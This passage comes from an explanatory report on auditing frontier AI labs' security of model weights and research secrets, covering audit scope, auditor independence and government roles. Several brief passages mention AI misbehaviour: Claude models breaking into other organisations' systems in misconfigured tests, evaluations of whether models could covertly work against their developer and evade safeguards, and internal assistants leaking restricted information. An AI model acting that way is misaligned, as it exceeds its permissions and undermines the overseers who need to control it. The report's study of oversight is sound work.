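| ISL5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | No remote work; vetted staff; nobody working across the most sensitive compartments; living quarters on site |

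The main idea is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the work so that few people know a complete method and one careless or disloyal employee can reveal only part of it. ISL1 and ISL2 cost little. From ISL3 the restrictions start to slow research, and at ISL4 and above they change how the whole organisation works. Experts from commercial cybersecurity doubted that measures such as soundproofing were worth the money, while those from intelligence agencies mostly considered them essential. An auditor assessing ISL4 is likely to hold one of those views.

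Know-how is harder to audit than model weights. Weights are stored in large files that take time to copy, and an auditor can count the copies and check the records of who opened them. A training method may fit into a few sentences, and someone can overhear it without taking anything from the building or leaving a trace in a log. Workshop participants said that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak in an overheard phone call.

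The auditors also can't search for insights until somebody has decided which ideas are secret, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that decision to the lab. Once the lab has a list, the auditors can take a sample and trace each insight through code, documents, chat, meetings and the people who know it. They can then log in as an ordinary member of another team and see what they can find, including by asking the lab's internal AI tools. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access may reveal restricted information to someone without permission to see it.

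A thorough audit may establish that the lab compartmentalizes information and that the compartments held in the cases examined, but it can't establish that nobody has talked. Auditors also can't do much about methods that outsiders can infer from a model's answers or speed, because tighter security inside the lab would not hide them.

### Claude Mythos Preview and a contractor's access

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would let a limited number of companies test Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to it the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), citing an unnamed person and documents its reporters had seen. According to the summary of Bloomberg's account in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez,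 2026), the group used the access of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. They guessed where the model was, helped by details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup.

The hackers had got into Mercor through another supplier, the open-source tool LiteLLM, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's environment and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

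The press accounts describe people using the model, not copying its weights. Auditors who examined only Anthropic's own network and weight store might therefore have given both a good report, perhaps accurately, and missed this weakness. To find it, they would have had to cover every outside account that could reach an unreleased model and every supplier that held information about where such models were, and to count the users at partner companies. About 40 companies had permission to use Mythos, and David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought thousands of people at those companies probably had access.

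### A recording device and staff warnings at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI found a thumb-sized device with a microphone plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Federal agents later arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with planting it, according to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*. No court had ruled on the charge when the story appeared. OpenAI fired the engineer and said it had no indication that he had inappropriately accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

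If OpenAI is right, an audit of those three assets would have found nothing wrong. *Saudi national accused of planting recording device in OpenAI executive conference room* (Compton and Casiano, 2026) reports that prosecutors allege OpenAI used the room for confidential discussions of research, product plans and business opportunities. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for regular sweeps for unauthorised devices, but lists them among the measures that protect the weights. A lab could therefore follow it fully in its data centres without ever sweeping the conference rooms at its headquarters.

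The FBI complaint also alleges that the engineer spent about a month asking an AI agent about meeting rooms and their calendars. The audit should therefore cover what internal assistants will reveal to an ordinary employee about colleagues' movements, information that few people would consider a research secret.

In November Reuters reported that OpenAI employees had been warning leaders and the board about weak security since before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Five people familiar with the matter said that most of the company's code sat in a single repository, where anyone with access could see details of projects unrelated to their own work, and that OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. In 2023 an outsider took details about GPT-4, and OpenAI said the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company.

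OpenAI disputes part of this description. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that its main repository contains neither the weights nor critical details of its models. The two descriptions are partly compatible, since a repository can reveal a lot about a project without holding its most important secrets. Auditors could settle much of the disagreement by opening the main repository from an ordinary engineer's account, but only if the audit's scope included it. They should also read earlier security complaints and interview the people who made them, because staff often know about a weak point long before it appears in a risk register.

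### Where the lab's responsibility ends

Some of the hardest decisions are about places and people the lab does not fully control. In a leased data centre, the lab may own the servers while the landlord employs the guards and maintains the cooling. A cloud provider controls even more than a landlord does. RAND expects an SL3 lab to secure its whole supply chain, down to the air conditioners, so a lab can't fairly claim that level for a model while ignoring a cloud company that stores a copy. The cleanest solution is a contract that lets the lab's auditors inspect the provider. Without one, the auditors can read the provider's audit reports and state how far they relied on them.

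A contractor with an engineer's access belongs in the audit's scope on the same terms as an engineer, because what matters is what a person can access. The lab can't examine every supplier of every supplier, but it can include suppliers that hold its information or whose software runs inside its network.

A foreign office belongs in the scope if anyone there can open the code or join the research chat, even if it has no servers. Most of RAND's analysis assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal weights in secret, but RAND warns that protecting them will be much harder in a country whose intelligence services use state power against organisations within its borders. The scope should list each country and what staff there can access.

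A rival may also copy a model's abilities without breaking in. In distillation, it sends the public model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In model extraction, it tries to reconstruct the model itself from such exchanges. Each request can look like ordinary use. Auditors can check whether the lab limits requests per account, as RAND expects at SL3, and looks for suspicious patterns. But they have no settled way to measure how much a determined rival could still learn, and RAND's experts agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was very uncertain.

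Once a lab has published a model's weights, guarding its own copies no longer keeps the weights secret. RAND leaves such models out, and auditors can also drop them from the list of assets to protect from theft. They may still want to confirm that the official download is the version the lab trained. They should keep the unpublished successor in scope, along with the methods used to develop it.

### A one-page scope for an invented lab

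Larkfield, a fictional lab, owns one data centre and leases two others. It gives 400 people access to its code: 340 employees, 25 of them in a foreign office, and 60 contractors. It rents extra computing power for research from cloud partner A. Cloud partner B sells access to Larkfield's newest model and holds its own copy of the weights.

| Item | What the auditors will cover |
|---|---|
| Claims to test | OC3 attackers probably could not steal unpublished weights from Larkfield's data centres or partner A (SL3). OC2 attackers probably could not steal its algorithmic insights (ISL2). |
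| Period | January 1 to June 30, 2027 |
| Weights | All copies, backups and intermediate versions at the three data centres and partner A; transfers between sites and to partner B; a search for copies missing from Larkfield's inventory |
| Insights | Twenty insights that the auditors pick from Larkfield's list and trace through code, documents, chat, meeting rooms and internal AI tools |
| Training data and code | Who can read or change them, and whether Larkfield would notice a change |
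| Customer data | Paths from customer accounts into internal systems; the SOC 2 report for the rest |
| Confinement of AI agents | Every test environment, including those that partners build; the agents' permissions; complete logs |
| People | All 400 with code access; administrators; landlords' and partner A's staff who can enter the server rooms or control the machines |
| Attack vectors | RAND's 38, minus the eight that only states are likely to manage, plus the six specific to insights and tampering with data or code |

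The second half of the page lists what Larkfield has left out.

| Left out | Why | What the omission costs |
|---|---|---|
| Partner B's systems | The contract gives Larkfield no right to inspect them | A thief could take the same weights from partner B, so Larkfield can't claim SL3 for its newest model as a whole |
| Insiders who want know-how | ISL2 does not cover them | Any of the 400 could walk out with a training method, or bug a meeting room, without contradicting the auditors' conclusion |
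| State attackers | Larkfield does not claim to stop them | The audit gives no reason to think that a foreign intelligence service would fail |
| Training data before it reaches Larkfield | Other organisations produce and store it | An attacker may already have planted something in it |
| Employees' homes | Privacy and expense | The auditors will test company laptops but won't know who can see the screens or overhear the calls |
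| What a rival could learn from the model's answers | No settled test exists | Larkfield may pass while a competitor copies some of the model's abilities |
| Two older models with published weights | Anyone can download them | Nothing as regards theft, but the auditors would not notice a tampered download |

Larkfield should close the gap at partner B first, by adding a right of inspection when it renews the contract. Until then, any public statement about SL3 should include, in the same sentence, that the auditors did not examine partner B, which holds the weights. Leaving insiders out of the claim about know-how is harder to fix, since ISL3 would require Larkfield to compartmentalize its research and limit what most of those 400 people can see. If the budget is tight, Larkfield could have the auditors trace ten insights instead of twenty. That would make the conclusion less certain, but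 dropping the contractors from the audit would leave out 60 people who have access to the code.

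## Choosing auditors: skills, independence and accreditation

Few firms, if any, could cover a scope like Larkfield's well on their own, so a lab will usually have to hire several and put one in charge. The lab also has to judge their competence largely for itself, because no existing accreditation shows that a firm can audit a frontier lab.

### The kinds of private auditor

Attestation firms are mostly accounting firms, along with bodies that certify companies against ISO standards. They are good at checking whether a control worked over a long period. For example, to check that a lab closes the accounts of people who leave, they might pick 25 of the year's leavers and compare the date each person left with the date their account was closed. They are less likely to find a route into the network that is missing from the lab's policies and diagrams. Schellman (2026), an American accounting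 firm that concentrates on IT compliance, sells SOC reports, ISO certification, FedRAMP assessments and AI red teaming. Most outsiders do not learn which firm examined a lab, because the auditor is named in the SOC 2 report, which they do not see.

Penetration-testing firms look for undocumented attack routes, combining small weaknesses into a path to something valuable. Brundage and colleagues note that these firms can find critical flaws that even highly qualified in-house teams have missed. Incident-response firms investigate real break-ins, so they know which records an investigator needs and can check whether the lab keeps them. Public accounts of either kind of work for frontier labs are scarce. Hacktron AI described its break-in at OpenAI, but a buyer can't easily find out which established firms have tried to reach a frontier lab's weights, or how far they got.

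AI security specialists combine hacking skills with knowledge of how labs train, store and run models. A prominent example is Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI named the company among the outside groups that had helped it test models for key risks. This work evaluated models rather than the lab's own security. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside scrutiny of how labs protect their model weights was still far less developed in January 2026 than ordinary security auditing. Specialists can also make mistakes. For example, an outside partner built the misconfigured tests in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems.

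Non-profit evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce mainly study what models do. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with all three and with Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the evaluation, the four organisations may see source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

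Security auditors should read the results, because an agent that works against its developer is a kind of insider, but these are still model evaluations. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses "third party assessments" to mean evaluations of models and their safeguards, and its *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) has the same focus. A long list of outside assessors is therefore weak evidence that anyone has inspected a lab's network. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier lab's safety and security culture.

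### Matching the auditors to the scope

The table is a rough judgement of what a typical firm of each kind can do. Individual firms vary a lot, so the buyer should ask for the names and past work of the people who will do the audit.

| Skill | Example of the work | Attestation firm | Penetration-testing or incident-response firm | AI security specialist | Non-profit evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
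| Cloud and identity | Work out who can reach each copy of the weights, including indirectly | Some: reviews access lists | Strong | Strong | Little |
| Hardware | Check that nobody can bypass a device that limits outgoing data | Little | Some: a few firms have hardware laboratories | Some | Little |
| Insider threat | Find out what a dishonest researcher could take | Some: checks how the lab hires staff and removes access | Some: can play the insider | Some | Little for people; strong for AI agents |
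| Physical security | Try to get past the guards; sweep a meeting room for microphones | Some: reviews data-centre controls | Some: certain firms test buildings | Little | Little |
| Machine-learning infrastructure | Follow the weights from training to customer use and find stray versions | Little | Some | Strong | Some |
| Control testing | Establish that a safeguard worked all year | Strong | Some | Some | Little |

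No type of auditor in the table is strong in every area, which is the main reason to hire a consortium. None is reliably strong on hardware or physical security, so a lab with ambitious claims may also need other specialists. Larkfield might hire an attestation firm to lead the audit and test controls, a penetration-testing firm to attack the network, an AI security specialist to trace the weights, and a small team to examine the meeting rooms.

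When several firms share an audit, each may assume another has covered the gap between them. The penetration testers might stop at the customer login page while the AI specialist starts inside the research network, and nobody would test whether an attacker could get from one to the other. Brundage and colleagues propose giving a lead auditor responsibility for the whole audit, including its scope, conclusions and report. Labs often buy penetration tests separately, so the contract should entitle the lead auditor to see those results too.

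An attestation firm is a natural choice to lead an audit because it has procedures for reviewing other people's work. But if nobody on its team can tell when a specialist is wrong, the firm may endorse conclusions it doesn't understand. The lead auditor should personally sign the findings. Brundage and colleagues report that research on financial auditing has linked this requirement to better results.

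### What accreditation shows

Several schemes vet security auditors, and a lab can use them to rule out firms that lack basic discipline. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets competence, consistency and impartiality requirements for bodies that certify management systems, including those that issue ISO 27001 certificates. A national accreditation body, such as ANAB in the United States or UKAS in Britain, reviews the certifier's procedures and staff and observes some of its audits. The standard forbids certifiers to sell consultancy on management systems, and a certifier that has carried out a company's internal audits must generally wait at least two years before certifying that company.

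For a SOC 2 report, licensed, independent accountants assess a company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) (Umesh, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, 2026). The profession's rules require them to be competent and to gather enough evidence for their opinion. Another firm normally reviews their practice every three years to check whether they followed professional standards, but it does not repeat the security work. The AICPA is revising the SOC 2 criteria and will take comments until January 15, 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). Labs and their critics could use the comment period to ask for criteria that address model weights.

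Schemes for penetration testers assess technical skill more closely. CREST, an international non-profit, reviews a company's methods and its handling of client data, and sets exams for individual testers. It also accredits incident-response firms. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre runs CHECK, which approves companies to test government systems and critical national infrastructure. CHECK testers need recognised qualifications and security clearance.

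None of these schemes requires a firm to show that it can find an intermediate version of a model on a forgotten research server, judge how a researcher might smuggle weights through an approved interface, or work out what an AI agent could do with its permissions. They also do not teach assessors a common way to decide whether a lab has reached SL3.

Accreditation to certify companies against ISO 42001 is little evidence of whether a firm can break into a training cluster, because the standard covers how an organisation manages AI. *AARC 360 Earns ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification Body Status* (2026) announces that one firm, AARC-360, has obtained this accreditation. A lab choosing between accredited firms could have its own engineers ask each one how it would search for weights missing from the inventory, since a weak answer would be more informative than another certificate.

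### AIUC-1 and its pairing with SOC 2

A newer scheme, AIUC-1, covers AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. The scheme has more than 50 controls across safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. An accredited auditor examines an agent's code, configuration and logs, while AIUC sends the agent thousands of hostile prompts to try to make it misbehave. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter.

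Schellman became the first accredited auditor in February 2026. Sensiba, another accounting firm, says it received provisional accreditation in the summer and full accreditation after AIUC watched it audit the AI agents of Cresta, a customer-service company (Sensiba, 2026). A scheme for accrediting auditors of frontier labs could also include an observed audit, because watching auditors work is a better test of their skill than reading their procedures.

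In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes it as a SOC 2 examination paired with AIUC-1 certification. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells both. The pairing gives a company that buys an AI agent more than either part would alone, since SOC 2 covers the supplier's general controls and AIUC-1 covers how the agent behaves. But AIUC-1 evaluates individual agents and agent systems, so a lab could obtain both for a coding assistant without letting anyone examine the servers that hold its unreleased models.

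AIUC also has an unusual number of roles: it writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* reports that the supplier chooses the auditor and decides which agent to submit, and cites Zack Korman's argument that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step. AIUC's founders reply that careless certification would cost them money, because they would have to pay for losses caused by the agents they insure.

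The reply is reasonable for losses that the policies cover. It would be much weaker if AIUC or a similar company extended the model to lab security. If a foreign intelligence service copied a lab's weights, most of the harm might fall on people who had no policy and could not make a claim.

### Judging independence

The White House Accord does not define an independent auditor, and Desai warns that two labs could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, calls for rules for auditors and argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

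Both firms sell audits and would probably benefit from rules that exclude cheaper competitors, but the argument is still sound. A lab's board can't easily tell a thorough audit from a superficial one by reading the report, so a firm that skips the difficult work can charge less and look much the same. This has already weakened SOC reports, with some firms promising a fast and easy process.

The lab usually pays for the audit, and the auditor hopes to be hired again the next year, which can weaken its independence. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, classes audits by hired vendors, including consultancies such as PwC and Deloitte, as "second-party" audits, although many buyers would call them independent. The fee should not depend on the result, but the auditor will still want repeat business. A lab can reduce this pressure by having an independent board committee, rather than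 the security department, appoint the auditor for a term of several years and approve any decision to dismiss it.

Even when money is not the problem, non-profits can depend on a lab because they need its permission to examine the next model. In a note on independence at the start of its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) said that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. METR deserves credit for telling readers, who can now take these terms into account. A security auditor may have to let the lab check its report for secrets before publication, but the contract should bar the lab from changing the conclusions.

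The lab can also influence the result by setting the scope. Desai gives the example of an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope, finds nothing wrong and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Auditors need the right to follow evidence beyond the original scope. If they find that a researcher's account also gives access to partner B's copy of Larkfield's weights, they should be able to investigate, or at least report that Larkfield stopped them.

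An auditor is also less independent if it helped build what it examines. Arthur Andersen was both auditor and consultant to the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed. Brundage and colleagues put the consulting fees at $27 million and the audit fees at $25 million, and note that the firm was auditing work it had helped design. Labs are likely to face the same problem on a smaller scale, because the few people who know how to protect model weights are also the ones a lab would ask for advice. A firm that designed Larkfield's weight store could help the auditors by explaining how it works, but should not audit it.

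Selling a lab other services can compromise an auditor's independence, even if those services don't directly involve the controls being audited. Many firms sell certification, SOC reports and penetration tests together, and a firm that earns most of its money from one lab's other contracts has a reason to keep that lab happy. Goodfire's work at OpenAI may be very useful, but it is partly a service to the lab and shows how close an evaluator and a lab can become. ITPro reports that Goodfire will help analyse models during training, for debugging and alignment, and that its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish its findings.

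In other fields, an auditor's independence is often considered under threat once a single client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit lasting several months and relying mainly on direct evidence could cost $1 million or more. A $1 million audit would make up 10% of annual fees for a firm earning $10 million, and 15% for a firm earning about $6.7 million. A large accounting firm would easily stay below both limits, but a small specialist might exceed them with its first client. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditing may need a higher threshold because there are so few frontier labs.

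Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid when staff move from labs to auditors. Schellman's announcement, for example, describes AIUC as founded by experts from Anthropic. People who recently left a lab may hold its shares, have friends there or hope to return. Their experience makes them better at auditing labs but less convincing as auditors of their former employer, so the audit team should disclose each member's past employers and shareholdings.

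Some people may distrust an auditor even if it is independent of the lab. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Trump administration officials had been wary of many evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. Such views seem unlikely to affect whether an auditor can copy a weight file from a laptop, but they could affect how seriously the auditor takes the consequences, so a team with mixed views would be easier to defend.

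### Proposals for better auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* contains the most detailed proposals for dealing with these problems. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC, who may gain work if labs adopt the proposals, though Brundage and colleagues note that not every author endorses every claim.

One proposal is to accredit auditors in tiers. The basic qualification would require an understanding of AI systems, audit methods and professional ethics. Further endorsements would cover specialities such as information security, biosecurity or evaluating models' capabilities. Organisations could qualify through their accredited staff and quality-control systems. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work, so a hardware expert could examine a lab's servers without first training as an auditor.

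One proposal would require cooling-off periods for staff who move between labs and audit firms, in either direction. A long ban could exclude many of the best-qualified people, so someone who had recently left a lab might instead take on a narrow technical task under supervision. The lead auditor would hold no direct stake in the lab, and everyone else on the team would disclose any shares they owned. Former employees of private companies often can't sell their shares quickly, so even those willing to give up a stake may find it difficult.

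Brundage and colleagues discuss alternatives to payment by the lab, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, large business customers and a levy on the industry. Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate results, but little financial reason to care about harm they aren't liable for. A levy or a regulator's fund seems better suited to the risk of stolen weights, since the harm could reach far beyond the lab and its customers. Somebody would still have to choose the auditors, and a fund that let each lab pick its own would solve only part of the problem. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well the alternatives work and did not recommend one, though they wanted progress by the end of 2026.

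Another proposal is a non-profit body that would audit the auditors. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The new body would set standards, accredit firms, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation. To check an audit, it could give a second team the same access and see whether that team reached the same conclusions. Government approval of its standards would give it authority, and as a private body it could pay enough to compete for staff. To limit the influence of labs and auditors, many of its board members would come from outside both industries.

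California's planned designation scheme and registry would supply part of this, but the state would struggle to judge the quality of audits because nobody has to send it the results. To check security audits, an oversight body's inspectors would need to see descriptions of a lab's worst weaknesses, which would make the body itself a target for spies.

### The shortage of auditors and the risk of box-ticking

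Strict rules on qualifications and independence could leave labs with almost no auditors to hire. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time at organisations dedicated to evaluating the safety of frontier AI. According to a report by the NTIA, the US telecommunications and information agency, one AI company observed that talent is concentrated inside private labs, which reduces the capacity for independent evaluation. Liability could shrink the supply further, because a small audit firm may refuse to examine the riskiest labs if one lawsuit could bankrupt it.

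Brundage and colleagues reply that consortia can combine existing skills, that universities have many suitable researchers, and that carefully limited legal protection would encourage auditors to take on difficult work. Their reply is more persuasive for security than for most other parts of AI auditing, because thousands of people already know how to test cloud systems, buildings and access controls. The shortage is of people who also understand training clusters and AI agents, but one or two of them can guide a larger team. Only a handful of labs need such an audit now, although they will all need one at the same time if they face the same deadline.

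The other objection is that accreditation rewards firms for following procedures whether or not they find anything. A firm might learn which documents an inspector wants and produce them for every client. Standards also take years to change, while labs change their systems in months. In financial auditing, PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly raised concerns about auditors who tick boxes and miss larger problems, so having an oversight body does not prevent this.

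Brundage and colleagues would keep the goals of an audit fixed and general while letting auditors adapt their methods. They would also make active attacks central to security audits, since an attack can expose weaknesses that no checklist includes. This is a good approach as long as the accrediting body judges audit firms by what they can find. For example, it could hide a dummy weight file and a few badly configured accounts in a practice network and see which firms find them. Firms would eventually learn to prepare for this test too, so the body would have to keep changing the network.

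## Dividing the work between cybersecurity firms and government agencies

A consortium of private firms can run test attacks on a lab's network, trace its model weights and check its records. A government agency can sometimes find out which labs a foreign intelligence service is currently trying to infiltrate, information that firms don't have. But agencies are slow, short of staff and close to politics, so whoever commissions an audit should use them only for tasks that firms can't do.

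### What agencies have and what they lack

The National Security Agency (NSA) spies on foreign communications and protects the US government's most sensitive networks. It might know, for example, that a foreign intelligence service has found a way into a brand of network switch that a lab uses. Private firms track state-backed hackers too, but they mostly learn about an attack after it has reached one of their clients.

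Agencies have staff cleared to read classified intelligence, some of whom have spent years breaking into well-defended foreign networks. Private testers can legally practise only on organisations that agree to it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's report on model weights, argues that commercial penetration testers cannot replicate advanced state techniques. This is probably right about zero-days, since an agency may hold several at once. The argument is weaker for simpler attacks, because good private testers use fake login pages and exploit badly configured servers every week.

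Agencies have legal powers that no auditor can acquire by contract. When OpenAI found a recording device in its conference room, it could fire the engineer it suspected, but only federal agents could arrest him. In November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its investigations involving AI. The task force has members from the FBI and the department's National Security Division, and its targets include foreign states that misuse the technology.

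Agencies struggle to hire and keep the people they would need. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks, lost about a third of its staff in 2025. A draft House bill implies funding of roughly $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) argues that this would not be enough, mainly for expert staff and classified computing facilities. Special hiring rules would let CAISI recruit faster but would not close the pay gap with industry.

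The government's slowness is also a problem. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Khan points out that four years later the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. A lab may replace most of its research systems in that time.

An agency may also struggle to convince people that it would judge every lab alike. Third Way, a centre-left think tank, contrasts the administration's export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 with its treatment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Third Way considers similarly capable. Officials later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. Anthropic had also clashed with the Pentagon earlier in 2026 over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Officials may have had good, undisclosed reasons, but an auditor's verdict is of little use if outsiders suspect that it depends on a lab's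 relationship with the White House.

### The IST survey on government's ability to check AI

An article about an IST survey is headlined "Government lacks ability to verify AI labs' claims, experts say" (Geller, September 2026), but the survey supports that claim less strongly than the headline suggests.

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports a survey of 111 people conducted between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Asked to name the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% of respondents chose the speed of response, 48% legal and regulatory frameworks, and 38% coordination between government and industry.

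The evidence on whether government can verify a lab's claims comes from written answers to a question about what the national security community understands least well, not from those percentages. Some respondents wrote that the government can't test AI systems independently, and others wrote that it depends on industry because it lacks in-house experts. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list the lack of independent testing among the areas of consensus, but in their fuller account they attribute this view to "a further cluster" of respondents without saying how many.

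The sample may also have attracted people who already worry about AI, because the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) recruited through professional networks and referrals. All respondents were in the United States, and only 16% named cybersecurity as an area of expertise. The survey closed just before the Hugging Face incident, according to IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. The answers may therefore already be out of date.

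More importantly, the written answers concern AI systems, not the networks and buildings of the companies that make them. An agency that has no good benchmark for a new model may still be excellent at testing a building's physical security. The survey is decent evidence that experienced officials doubt the government's ability to evaluate models, but it provides almost no evidence on whether the NSA could audit a data centre.

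### What each agency does now

Several agencies already work with frontier labs, but none is publicly known to audit a lab's own defences regularly.

| Agency | Main work relevant to AI labs | Closest it comes to a security audit |
|---|---|---|
| NSA (US) | Foreign intelligence; protecting secret networks; judging models' hacking skills | Helping companies to secure data centres and AI technology |
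| CISA (US) | Defending civilian federal networks; advising operators of critical infrastructure | Guidance, warnings and some testing on request |
| FBI (US) | Investigating hackers, spies and thieves of trade secrets | Investigating a suspected crime at a lab |
| CAISI (US) | Evaluating models | Looking for security flaws in products |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Evaluating models and their safeguards | Testing whether safeguards prevent misuse |
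| National Cyber Security Centre (UK) | Guidance; help with serious attacks; approving private testers under CHECK | Advising a lab that asks for help |
| AI Office (EU) | Enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Requesting information; receiving outside reviews from signatories to the Code of Practice |

CAISI's product tests differ from audits of a lab's own security. In July 2025 it worked with OpenAI to find weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf. Someone who hijacks such an agent could do a lot of damage to that user, but OpenAI can't learn from the flaw who is able to copy its model weights. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a similar focus, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models' capabilities and the state of their safeguards.

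The National Cyber Security Centre has extensive expertise in protecting networks because it is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. A British lab worried about spies or dishonest staff can also ask for advice from the National Protective Security Authority, part of the domestic intelligence service MI5. Both mostly advise organisations rather than inspect them. The AI Office, by contrast, has legal power over labs, but it is not an intelligence agency and has no hackers of its own to send to them.

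The US government's new Super Intelligence Force could change how the United States divides this work. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). He is well placed to bring intelligence agencies into lab security, though that may make some labs and foreign governments uneasy.

### Whether Executive Order 14409 covers a lab's own security

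The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up a voluntary framework for examining models with strong hacking skills. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the NSA decides which models pass the threshold and count as "covered frontier models". A company can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The company can also help choose those partners. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence.

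The framework doesn't provide for checking a lab's own security. The benchmark measures how well a model could attack other people's computers. The order mentions cybersecurity and insider risk as conditions on the government's access to a model, so these conditions mainly protect the model while officials are handling it. The order's opening section makes it government policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but none of the tasks that follow involves examining how a lab stores its weights. Officials have decided not to publish the finished framework, so outsiders can't see whether it goes further.

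The order may still help labs indirectly. It creates a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate to find software flaws and distribute fixes, and labs use much of the same software as everyone else.

NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum signed three days later, deals more directly with the labs' own defences. It directs the secretaries of defense and energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI technologies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that this could include sharing information, joint testing and technical support. The NSA could therefore test a lab's defences if the lab agreed, but the memorandum, as the report describes it, does not set an audit standard or require labs to accept help.

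### Defence contractors: private assessors first, then the government

Other industries have already had to divide security work between private firms and the state. The US Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) checks how contractors protect sensitive government information, and the assessor changes as the stakes rise:

- **Level 1:** The contractor assesses itself every year against 15 basic requirements.
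- **Level 2:** The contractor must meet the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, to which RAND also refers at SL3. Some contractors may assess themselves, but most need an accredited private assessor every three years.
- **Level 3:** After passing the private assessment, the contractor must meet 24 further requirements, and the department's own assessors examine it every three years.

When the department wrote the rules, it expected about 139,000 companies to need Level 1, about 77,000 to need a private assessor and about 1,500 to need Level 3. Government assessors would therefore see fewer than 1% of the companies, and only after a private firm had checked the basics at each one.

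The case of MORSECORP, a contractor, shows why the department relies less on self-assessment under CMMC than it did before. In January 2021 the company reported a score of 104 out of a possible 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142, on a scale that goes down to −203. MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, after receiving a subpoena. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case.

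A lab and its auditors could copy CMMC's order of work, with firms checking the basics before scarce government specialists arrive. The CMMC levels themselves are less suitable, because a frontier lab would belong at the top from the start. The levels are designed for a huge number of suppliers, most of which hold little that a foreign state would spend $10 million to steal.

### Banks: private attackers under official supervision

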